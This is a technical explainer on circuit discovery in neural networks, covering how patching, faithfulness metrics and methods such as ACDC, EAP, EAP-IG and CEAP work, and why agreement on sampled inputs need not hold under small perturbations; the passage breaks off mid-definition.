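# Sampling-based circuit discovery and the missing guarantee of faithfulness under perturbation

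## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to call it faithful?

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the part of a trained neural network that produces one behaviour, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence or recognising a certain traffic sign. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that a person can follow. They hope that a small part of the network performs most of the computation for any one task. If they can isolate that part, they can study it closely and may be able to predict how the network will act on inputs they have not tried.

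To check that they have found the right circuit, researchers run it on a finite set of inputs, with substitute values for everything outside it, and compare its output with that of the whole network. If the two agree closely, they call the circuit faithful. But researchers try only a few substitute values, and agreement on the inputs and values they test does not guarantee agreement on others, even very similar ones. How serious this is depends on how they define a circuit and what they measure when they call one faithful.

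### The network as a graph

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several earlier studies had followed. Researchers pick a behaviour, collect inputs that bring it out, and choose a metric for it. They then draw the network as a graph and remove pieces for as long as the behaviour survives.

A network can be drawn as a computational graph, in which nodes are components that compute something and edges carry values from one component to another. The same network has many such graphs, because researchers choose how finely to divide it, a choice known as granularity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies small vision networks. In the one that classifies handwritten digits, each node is a single neuron, a unit that outputs one number. In the others, each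 node is a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a local pattern.

Researchers usually divide language models into larger parts. Most of these models are transformers, and the usual nodes are attention heads, which move information from one word position to another, and MLPs, which transform the information at a single position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and every later component reads from that total. A head in an early layer can therefore feed one in a late layer directly, and the graph needs an edge for each such pair. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in it.

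A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that researchers claim is responsible for the behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write the network as $G = (V, E)$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$, and the circuit as $C = (V_C, E_C)$, with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. Everything in the graph outside the circuit is the complement. Circuits are not marked in the graph, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the ones researchers find vary with how they draw the graph, select edges and measure faithfulness.

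### A running example

The most studied circuit in a language model completes prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the natural next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. A simple procedure solves it by listing the names so far, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

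Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the part of GPT-2 small that does this. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. A positive difference means the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. The average difference across 100,000 prompts was 3.56. The circuit they proposed contains 26 attention heads.

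Their experiments also needed prompts for which the task has no answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". It has the same structure as the John and Mary prompt, but no name occurs twice, so nothing indicates whether to output Gary or Nora. Researchers call the John and Mary prompt the clean input and this one the corrupted input. A good corrupted input changes the information the task depends on and otherwise stays as close as possible to the clean input.

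### Patching, and what to patch in

Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means keeping the whole network but overwriting the activations of the circuit's complement, the values that its components compute during a run. They cannot simply remove the complement, because the remaining components still need inputs. In the running example, they first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation. They then run it on the clean prompt, replace the activation of each component outside the circuit with the stored one, and read off the logits. Information about John and Mary can now reach the output only through the circuit.

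*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) lists interchange interventions, causal mediation analysis and causal tracing among the other names for patching. Researchers often call it "ablation" when the aim is to remove a component's contribution. They can patch a node, which passes the change to every later component, or a single edge, which passes it only to the component at the edge's far end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of an edge as the metric on the ordinary run minus the metric on the run with that edge patched. Such measurements help researchers choose what to keep in the circuit. A faithfulness test instead patches everything outside the circuit at once.

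The result depends on what value replaces the component's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but it deletes the entire output, including any part that stays the same across prompts and that later components use as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary for this reason, and they found that it gave noisy results.

To patch with noise, researchers add random numbers to the input vectors that represent the clean prompt's words, run the model on these noisy vectors, and patch in the resulting activations. This disrupts information that depends on the exact words, though how much survives depends on the strength of the noise. Miller and colleagues warn that patching in zeros or using noise can put the model into states far from any it normally reaches.

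A mean value is the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. If they had used the task's own prompts, which all repeat a name, the average would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, which is half of the solution. They also averaged separately within each template so that each position in the sentence kept its grammatical role.

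A resampled value is the component's actual activation on one corrupted prompt. It keeps what the two prompts share (the grammar, the store, the fact that a person should come next) and replaces the rest. Unlike an average, it also gives the complement specific information about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampled values, following an argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that could really occur.

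The choice of patch value changes what a circuit has to do. With zeros, a circuit for the running example has to include whatever makes the model predict a name. With means or resampled values, the complement still does that, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task cannot be separated from the ablation method, and show that changing the patch value can change a circuit's score a great deal.

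### Two ways to measure faithfulness

In language-model work the usual measure is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Write $M$ for the logits of the full model and $F$ for the logits of the same model with the complement patched. Then the share is

$$\frac{F_{\text{Mary}} - F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}} - M_{\text{John}}} \times 100.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model gives Mary a logit of 16 and John a logit of 12, a difference of 4. With the complement patched, Mary gets 14.5 and John 11.5, a difference of 3, so the circuit has recovered 75% of the logit difference. A score above 100% would mean that the circuit favours Mary more strongly than the model does, and a score below zero would mean that it favours John. Wang and colleagues found that the real circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives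 the 87% that later work often cites.

The other measure is a yes-or-no test. Researchers fix a tolerance, δ, and count the circuit as faithful on an input if its output lies within δ of the model's. Hadad and colleagues apply this to the logit of the correct class. If $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ the circuit with its complement patched, $z$ an input and $k$ the correct class, they require

$$|f_G(z)[k] - f_C(z)[k]| \le \delta.$$

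In their main experiments, δ is 2.0 for handwritten digits and 5.0 for traffic signs. They also call this quantity a logit difference, but they compare two networks on one answer, whereas Wang and colleagues compare two answers within one network.

The two measures can disagree. If patching lowers both logits in the invented example by 5, Mary gets 11 and John gets 7. The difference is still 4, so the circuit recovers 100% of it, but the logit for the right answer is off by 5, so the circuit fails at a tolerance of 2. If Mary instead stays at 16 while John rises to 17, the gap on the right answer is zero and the circuit passes at any tolerance, even though the wrong name now has the higher logit. Calling a circuit faithful therefore always requires specifying a metric. Conmy and colleagues mostly compare the full set of output probabilities using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how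 far one probability distribution is from another.

Researchers normally compute whichever metric they pick on a list of inputs. Hadad and colleagues call methods "sampling-based" if they judge a circuit by evaluating the metric directly on a batch of inputs, and note that such methods also take patch values from a finite set. A method is sampling-based if it decides what to keep by looking at finitely many cases, which need not be random, so a hand-picked list of prompts would count. In the experiments of Hadad and colleagues, the sampling-based method uses three test images of a single class and patches the complement with a single fixed value, zero. The work of Wang and colleagues and that of Conmy and colleagues also qualify as sampling-based.

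### Faithful, small and correct

A faithful circuit need not be small. The whole network is perfectly faithful to itself, but we learn nothing from that. Some definitions obscure the difference between faithfulness and size by requiring circuits to be small. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for example, describe circuits as the *minimal* subgraphs responsible for a task. Hadad and colleagues separate the two properties by first fixing a test for faithfulness and then asking whether any part of the circuit can be removed while the rest still passes.

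A faithful circuit also doesn't need to contain everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They then removed these backup heads from the circuit, along with some heads that lower the right answer's logit, and the reduced circuit was about as faithful as the full one. They therefore test separately for minimality (every node in the circuit matters) and completeness (no node that the model uses is missing).

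A faithful circuit need not give correct answers, because faithfulness compares the circuit with the model. Researchers use the right answer only to decide which logits to read. GPT-2 small makes mistakes on the indirect object task. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that it prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because its scoring is stricter than a comparison of two names. If the model picks John when the right answer is Mary, a faithful circuit also picks John. A circuit that picked Mary would do better at the task but describe the model less accurately. Hadad and colleagues avoid the issue by using only images that the network classifies correctly (or, for a network that predicts a number, images with a small error), so their results concern agreement in cases where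 the model was right.

### Three claims that a score might support

Suppose a paper reports that a circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. In the narrowest reading, this means the circuit recovered 87% on average over the tested prompts, with the patch values used. The measurement establishes that claim, unless the code has a bug.

Most readers will also want to know whether the circuit would do about as well on fresh prompts from the same source. If the tested prompts were random draws from that source, ordinary statistical inference can answer this, and more prompts make the estimate tighter. The inference applies only to that source, which for Wang and colleagues means their templates. They also tested prompts outside the templates by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model preferred the wrong name on 23% of these prompts, against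 0.7% of the originals. Some heads in the circuit also behaved in a way not seen on the original prompts, and Wang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover this behavior. Even within the templates, single prompts may score far above or below the 87% average.

The strongest faithfulness claim covers every input in a region. For example, if the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a traffic sign can change by at most a small amount, ε, the claim is that the circuit stays within δ of the model on every image that can result. A single failure refutes this claim, even if the circuit does well on average. Successful tests alone cannot establish it, because a continuous range always contains untested images. Text is discrete, but the activations that researchers patch into a language model are vectors of real numbers, so the few values they test also lie in a continuous range.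 Hadad and colleagues criticize sampling-based methods with claims of this kind in mind, because a circuit can match the model on every image in the batch and then diverge from it after a change in the pixels too small to see.

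## How do the methods decide which components to keep?

A faithfulness test scores a proposed circuit, but researchers cannot find a circuit by testing every candidate because there are far too many. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Each edge is either in a circuit or out of it, so there are $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls the search for a minimal circuit intractable and says this is why so many approximate methods exist.

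Most of these methods replace the one huge search with many small decisions. They measure or estimate how much each component or edge affects a metric on a list of prompts, then keep those whose effect passes a cut-off. They differ mainly in how they calculate the effect and whether they account for what they have already removed.

### Patching one edge at a time

The most direct way to find out whether an edge matters is to patch it and measure the effect on the model's output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) for this test: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one on the clean prompt with the edge patched. The first two can be reused for other edges, so each further edge requires one more forward pass per pair of prompts. Researchers then keep every edge whose effect exceeds a threshold, or keep a fixed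 number of edges with the largest effects.

Patching components one at a time takes many forward passes. Hanna and colleagues use 1,000 sentences for the John and Mary task, so patching every edge of GPT-2 small on all of them takes about 32 million runs, and GPT-2 small is a tiny model by current standards. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. If each neuron counts as a separate node at each position of a 1,024-token prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one), Chinchilla has 2.7 billion nodes, and each would need its own forward pass for every pair of prompts.

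Patching one component at a time can also miss components that matter, even when every measurement is exact. Suppose a toy network outputs $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ come from separate components. Both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The clean output is $\min(1, 2) = 1$. Patching $a$ alone gives $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, and patching $b$ alone gives the same result. Both components score zero, so any threshold above zero removes them both, and the output drops to 0. Each component is dispensable while the other is present, but patching one at a time doesn't test removing both. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small cause the same problem in a real model.

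Researchers can also patch in the other direction by running the corrupted prompt and restoring one component to its clean value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this denoising and treats it as a test of whether a component is sufficient, whereas the usual direction, noising, tests whether it is necessary. In the toy network, restoring either component alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising gives each a score of 1. But denoising would miss both components if the output were $\min(a, b)$, because restoring either one alone would leave the output at 0, while noising would find both.

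### ACDC: pruning from the output backwards

Conmy and colleagues designed a method that takes earlier removals into account. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it goes through the incoming edges one by one. It patches an edge with its activation from the corrupted prompt, keeps all the previously removed edges patched as well, and checks how much worse the remaining graph now matches the model. The edge goes permanently if

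$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph at this point, $e$ is the edge under test, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, averaged over the prompts. The researcher picks the threshold $\tau$.

In the toy network, using the change in output in place of the KL divergence, ACDC does better than patching each component separately. If it tests $a$ first, it removes $a$ because the output doesn't change. Removing $b$ would then take the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps $b$, and the resulting circuit reproduces the output. If ACDC tests $b$ first, it keeps $a$ instead. Both circuits pass the test, and which one ACDC returns depends only on the order. Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which ACDC visits a node's incoming edges as a setting to choose. They go from later layers to earlier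 ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and report one case in which the order affected their results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that small differences in the inputs can also change which edges are kept, because a greedy method has to pick among edges that can replace one another.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but puts no useful limit on the total. The KL divergence starts at zero and each removal adds less than $\tau$, so after a thousand removals it could in principle approach $1{,}000\,\tau$. Conmy and colleagues report results for a small model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. With $\tau = 0.095$, ACDC kept 34 of the graph's 1,377 edges, and the circuit's KL divergence from the model was 1.2, about thirteen times the threshold. The average logit difference between right and wrong variable names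 was 0.48 in the full model but −1.7 in the circuit, so the circuit favoured wrong names. With $\tau = 0.005$, ACDC kept 258 edges, the divergence was 0.33 and the logit difference was 0.58. Researchers therefore have to measure the finished circuit separately, and they usually run ACDC at many thresholds to see how size trades off against faithfulness.

The threshold also affects which kinds of component are kept. On the John and Mary task, a run with $\tau = 0.0575$ found nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but missed all the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Conmy and colleagues found those only after cutting the threshold by a factor of about 14, which also added some heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

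The choice of metric also affects whether ACDC keeps these heads. If researchers use ACDC to keep the logit difference high instead of the KL divergence low, removing a head that works against the right answer improves the score, so ACDC always removes that head. Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which this version recovered such heads. They also considered requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference. This was unstable, because whether an edge helps or hurts depends on whether the circuit's logit difference is currently above or below the model's, which depends on the order of earlier removals.

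These decisions are based on few prompts. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template for the John and Mary task, and 100 for a task in which the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For a third task, which tests whether a model continues a sequence it has already seen, they used 40 passages of 300 tokens. The run that found the nine heads took only eight minutes on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, because they used a coarse graph that did not separate the different inputs of each head. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* states. Each test still needs a fresh run of the model on every prompt, which takes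 a lot of compute for large models.

### EAP: estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids patching the edges altogether. It uses calculus to estimate what would happen if somebody did. Write $a$ for the activation that an edge carries on the clean prompt $x$, $a'$ for its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $M$ for the metric. The estimated effect of patching the edge is

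$$(a' - a)^\top \, \nabla_a M(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(x)$ measures how fast the metric changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. EAP multiplies this rate by the distance the activation would move. For example, if a one-number activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the metric falls by 0.1 for each unit of increase, the estimate is $3 \times (-0.1) = -0.3$. Real activations are vectors, so EAP does this for each coordinate and adds the results. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation to activation patching, and it is exact only if the metric changes linearly with the activation from $a$ to $a'$.

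The method needs few passes because it computes all the slopes together. Researchers run the model forward once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt to get $a$ and $a'$ for every edge. They then run one backward pass, as in training, to compute the slope of the metric with respect to every activation in the network. In the formula of Hanna and colleagues, all the edges into a node share the slope at that node's input, so each edge then needs only a multiplication and a sum. For GPT-2 small, this takes three passes per pair of prompts, while exact patching takes more than 32,000.

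Researchers then average the scores over pairs of prompts, but they differ on when to drop the sign. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* drops the sign of each score before averaging. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, average first and then drop the sign. Suppose patching an edge raises the metric by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The edge scores 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Kramár and colleagues choose the first rule to prevent this cancellation.

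The last step is to sort the edges by score and keep the top $k$. The method does not specify $k$. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports results for every possible value. Sun builds circuits from the top 200 components in a model with over 79,000 edges and calls this a naive procedure that works quite well in practice. For most of the analysis, though, Sun applies no cut-off and compares the full lists of scores, which Sun calls "soft circuits".

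EAP does not work with the KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommend. EAP takes the metric's slope before any patching, when the output is still the model's own and its divergence from the model is zero. The KL divergence is smooth and never negative, so zero is its minimum, and its slope there is also zero. Every edge therefore gets a score of zero, and EAP cannot rank them. Researchers who use EAP instead choose a metric such as the logit difference, whose slope at that point is normally not zero.

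*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compares EAP's estimates with exact patching on the Python documentation task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects, and on average they made an edge look about twice as important as it was. Even so, on two of the three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. The reason is not obvious, but it may be partly that a ranking only has to put the important edges near the top, even if the estimated sizes are badly wrong. The paper also notes that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. It recommends running EAP first to discard most of the graph and then ACDC on what is left, a combination that beat EAP alone on the documentation task.

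### Important components that look unimportant

In the toy network, EAP gives the same wrong answer as exact patching, for a slightly different reason. On the clean input, $a + b = 2$, well above the ceiling of 1. A small change in $a$ or $b$ leaves the output at 1, so both slopes, and therefore both scores, are zero. A single slope can also miss effects that exact patching would catch. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways this happens in attribution patching (AtP), the version that scores nodes instead of edges.

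Slope-based estimates of a patch's effect can fail when an attention head is saturated. At each word position, a head compares a vector called a query with a vector called a key at each position it can attend to, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The head is saturated when one position has nearly all the weight, so small changes in that position's key make almost no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight on a position is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ depends on the key, and that $s$ is 8 on the clean prompt and −8 on the corrupted one. Patching the key reduces the weight from 0.9997 to 0.0003. But the slope at $s = 8$ is only about 0.0003, and multiplying it by the distance of 16 predicts a drop of about 0.005, which is too small by a factor of nearly 200.

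Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the slope only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a task with Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, this change accounted for most of the improvement on attention nodes.

The other way involves cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read from it. Suppose patching it has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value, and the component falls far down the ranking.

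To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the slope through that layer to zero. A component whose indirect effect runs through the blocked layer gets a quite different estimate on that pass. They then average the absolute values of the estimates. As evidence that cancellation had caused the low scores, they examined three badly underrated nodes that this procedure had moved up the ranking. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if something cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled each other.

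Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP\* and recommend it as a filter. Researchers work down the AtP\* ranking from the top and patch each node exactly, which exposes any node that the estimate overrated. A node that the estimate underrated may be too far down the ranking for them to reach, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check on the remaining nodes. Neither step helps with the toy network, because they define a node's importance as the effect of patching that node alone, and that effect really is zero for both $a$ and $b$.

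### EAP-IG: averaging the slope along a path

Hanna and colleagues deal with flat spots by taking the slope at several places. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients, which other researchers developed to find out which parts of an input a model relies on. There is no sentence halfway between "John bought flowers" and "Naomi bought flowers", but the model turns each word into a vector before it does anything else, and vectors can be mixed in any proportion. EAP-IG runs the model on a series of such mixtures and averages the slopes:

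$$(a' - a)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_a M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, so the method needs about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP.

This fixes the problem in the toy network. Along the path from the corrupted to the clean input, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until they reach 0.5, where their sum hits the ceiling, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so both components get a score of size 0.5. With five steps, the slope is 1 for the mixtures at 0.2 and 0.4 and 0 for the other three, so each score has size 0.4. Both components are now scored as important, even though patching either one alone has no effect.

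Mixing two prompts also makes the KL divergence usable, because the mixture gives a different output from the clean prompt, and the slope is generally not zero away from the lowest point. In Pythia-160M, however, Wu and colleagues found that rounding turned some very small probabilities into exact zeros, which made the KL divergence infinite, so they went back to differences of logits and probabilities for their main results.

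Hanna and colleagues turned scores into circuits with a greedy search over the scored edges, because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges. They then deleted any node that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. A node with no incoming edges receives only corrupted values, so it is effectively outside the circuit. They tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They hoped to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

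Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks, with between 190 and 2,000 examples each. On every task, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that this version of EAP-IG also has the best average result on MIB, a shared benchmark for such methods. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from exact patching effects, to see how EAP would perform with perfect estimates. These circuits were sometimes more faithful than those from either method, so the approximation sometimes reduces faithfulness. They add that scoring each edge separately, even with exact scores, may work less well than a procedure like ACDC.

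### CEAP: weighting each slope by the movement

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by an unweighted average of the slopes. This is reasonable if the activation changes at a steady rate as the input moves from corrupted to clean, but in a network with many nonlinear functions it usually doesn't. The activation may hardly change over the first half of the path and then jump, in which case the slopes in the second half should count for more.

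This can change the ranking. Suppose the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches, $y_1^2 + 0.8\,y_2$, where $y_1 = x^2$ and $y_2 = x$ are the activations to be scored. Over the path, the first branch, $(x^2)^2$, changes by 1 and the second, $0.8x$, changes by 0.8, so the first matters more. Exact patching gives the same two numbers, since setting $y_1$ back to 0 at the end of the path lowers the output from 1.8 to 0.8, and setting $y_2$ back to 0 lowers it from 1.8 to 1.

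Integrated gradients puts them in the opposite order. The slope of the output with respect to $y_1$ is $2y_1 = 2x^2$, and the activation changes by 1 in total, so the first branch scores

$$1 \times \int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.67.$$

The slope with respect to $y_2$ is always 0.8, so the second branch scores 0.8. The first branch scores lower because $y_1$ mostly changes near the end of the path, where its slope is steepest, but a plain average gives the flat early part equal weight.

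Wu and colleagues replace integrated gradients with a quantity called conductance, and call the resulting method conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. They divide the path into $K$ steps and multiply the slope at each step by the distance the activation actually moves during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a M(x^k)^\top \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right),$$

where $x^k$ is the mixture after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the edge's activation there. As the steps get smaller, the score of the first branch approaches $\int_0^1 2y_1\,dy_1 = 1$. The second branch still scores 0.8, so the order is now right.

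They explain this with a proof about functions that are a sum of branches, each with its own activation. A scoring rule preserves order if it gives one branch a larger score than another (ignoring signs) exactly when patching that branch changes the output by more. Conductance always preserves order for these functions. Adding up slope times movement along a path gives the total change in the branch, just as adding up speed times time gives the distance travelled, so the conductance score equals the exact effect of patching, apart from its sign.

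Wu and colleagues use a piecewise linear function to show that integrated gradients lacks the property. The branches change by 2/3 and 1, and the paper reports their integrated-gradient scores as 10/3 and 3. An error in a change of variable makes both scores three times too large, but the correct values, 10/9 and 1, are still in the wrong order, so the theorem holds.

The theorem is about exact integrals, so the number of steps matters in practice. With $K = 5$, conductance gives the first branch in the example above only 0.74, which is below 0.8, so the order is wrong again. With $K = 200$, the number that Wu and colleagues use for GPT-2 and the Pythia models, it gives 0.99. Integrated gradients with the five points that Hanna and colleagues use gives 0.88, which puts the branches in the right order only because the coarse sum overshoots the true integral.

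A greater limitation is that the theorem covers only sums of separate branches. In the toy network with the ceiling, conductance gives each component a score of 0.5, although patching either one has no effect. Wu and colleagues argue that sums are still the right case to study because the residual stream is a sum. But later components transform what they read from it, so an edge in an early layer is rarely a separate branch of the final output.

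In experiments, CEAP circuits were no more faithful overall than EAP-IG circuits, but repeating the search on new samples produced circuits that were as similar to one another as EAP-IG's, or more similar. For most sentence types in a grammar task on GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached a given level of faithfulness with fewer edges. The comparison was inconclusive on the John and Mary task and the task with years. Wu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Both methods score edges along a path that the intact model follows, but after everything outside the circuit has been patched, the activations follow a different path, and the scores may no longer apply.

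### Learning which edges to keep

Another family of methods trains a mask for all edges together instead of scoring each one separately. Subnetwork Probing, as adapted by Conmy and colleagues, gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean activation (at 1) with its corrupted one (at 0). Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers at once to keep the KL divergence low while keeping as few components as possible. A setting called $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favor fewer components, so it controls the circuit's size as $\tau$ does in ACDC. At the end, researchers round every number to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies the idea to edges in models as large as CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters that needed 32 H100 GPUs to prune. The paper reports that EAP is faster on small datasets, and that circuits in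 large models can still have hundreds of edges.

Training the mask values jointly lets the method detect the effect of removing components together. In the toy network, with mask values $p$ and $q$, the output is $\min(1, p+q)$, so training cannot push both values to zero without a penalty. But if the penalty for keeping components is $p + q$, every pair that adds up to 1 is equally good. If training stops near $p = q = 0.5$, the masked network matches the model perfectly, but rounding then keeps both components or neither. Researchers therefore have to test the rounded circuit, since that is the one they report.

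### Two sources of error

The methods can misjudge the effect of a patch. Saturated attention, cancelling effects and badly weighted averages all make the estimated effect differ from the result of actually patching the edge on the same prompts. Anyone who has enough compute for the forward passes can remove this error by patching the edge and measuring the metric directly. AtP\* does this for the nodes at the top of its list, and ACDC does it for every edge.

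The methods can also go wrong because they test only finitely many cases, and exact patching doesn't fix that. Sun defines an edge's importance as its expected effect over the task's whole input distribution. In practice, researchers average over the 50 or 1,000 prompts they have. Each clean prompt usually has only one corrupted partner, so they also test each edge with only one replacement value per prompt. An edge that makes no difference when its value comes from the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi might make a difference with another value. Most combinations of removals also go untested, as the toy network showed.

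EAP-IG and CEAP follow a continuous path from one input to another, but they use it only to compute slopes of the full model, at five points in one case and 200 in the other. They don't check whether the circuit agrees with the model at any point between the two inputs. The path is also a single line through a space with thousands of dimensions, so a tiny change to the input in almost any direction leads off it. The theorem about conductance doesn't cover inputs off the line, because it concerns only the change from one end to the other.

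## Why does agreement on tested inputs not carry over to nearby ones?

A component can be idle at every input that researchers test but start to matter a short distance away. A network with one input and two components is enough to show how this happens:

$$f(x) = h_1 + h_2, \qquad h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

ReLU, which many real networks use, returns its argument if the argument is positive and zero otherwise. So $h_2$ stays at zero until $x$ reaches 1 and then rises ten times as fast as $x$. Suppose researchers test circuits on two inputs, 0.90 and 0.98, and accept any circuit whose output is within δ = 0.2 of the model's.

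On both inputs $h_2$ is zero, so the methods described so far discard it. Zero patching replaces a zero with a zero, and so does mean patching, because the average of two zeros is zero. EAP, with 0.98 as the clean input and 0.90 as the corrupted one, multiplies a slope of 1 by a change of 0. EAP-IG and CEAP also use points between the two inputs, but $h_2$ is zero there as well. The remaining circuit, $\{h_1\}$, has no error on either input.

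At $x = 1.03$, which is 0.05 away from 0.98, the model outputs $1.03 + 0.3 = 1.33$ and the circuit outputs 1.03. The error is 0.3, well over the tolerance. The circuit would still have passed a third test at 1.01, where $h_2$ is active but setting it to zero changes the output by only 0.1.

Hadad and colleagues found a possible counterpart of $h_2$ in a network that classifies small colour photographs. For a photograph of a bird, their sampling-based search kept three filters in the network's first layer, while a search that checked a whole region kept those three and a fourth. They then changed the photograph's pixels by at most 0.015, too little for a person to notice. Much of the change fell below the bird, and only the fourth filter responded there with strong positive values. They suggest, from this single example, that this may be why the filter helps.

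### Two definitions that cover a region

Hadad and colleagues define two properties that a circuit can have over a region. For input robustness, researchers choose reference inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, a radius ε and a fixed patch value α for the complement, which they write $\overline{C}$. The region $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every input within ε of at least one reference input. In their experiments, this means that each pixel can move by at most ε. The circuit is input-robust if

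$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta.$$

For every input in the region, the circuit's output with its complement held at α must stay within δ of the full model's output.

In the toy network, a reference input of 0.98 and ε = 0.05 give a region from 0.93 to 1.03. If the patch value for $h_2$ is zero, the error at $z$ is $10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$, which exceeds 0.2 for every input above 1.02, so the circuit $\{h_1\}$ is not input-robust. With a patch value of 0.15, however, the same circuit is input-robust, because the true value of $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.3 throughout the region and the error, which is its distance from 0.15, never exceeds 0.15.

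Patching robustness keeps the input fixed and varies the patch. Write $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ for the set of activations that the complement takes when the full network runs on inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$. The circuit is patching-robust if, for every reference input $x_j$,

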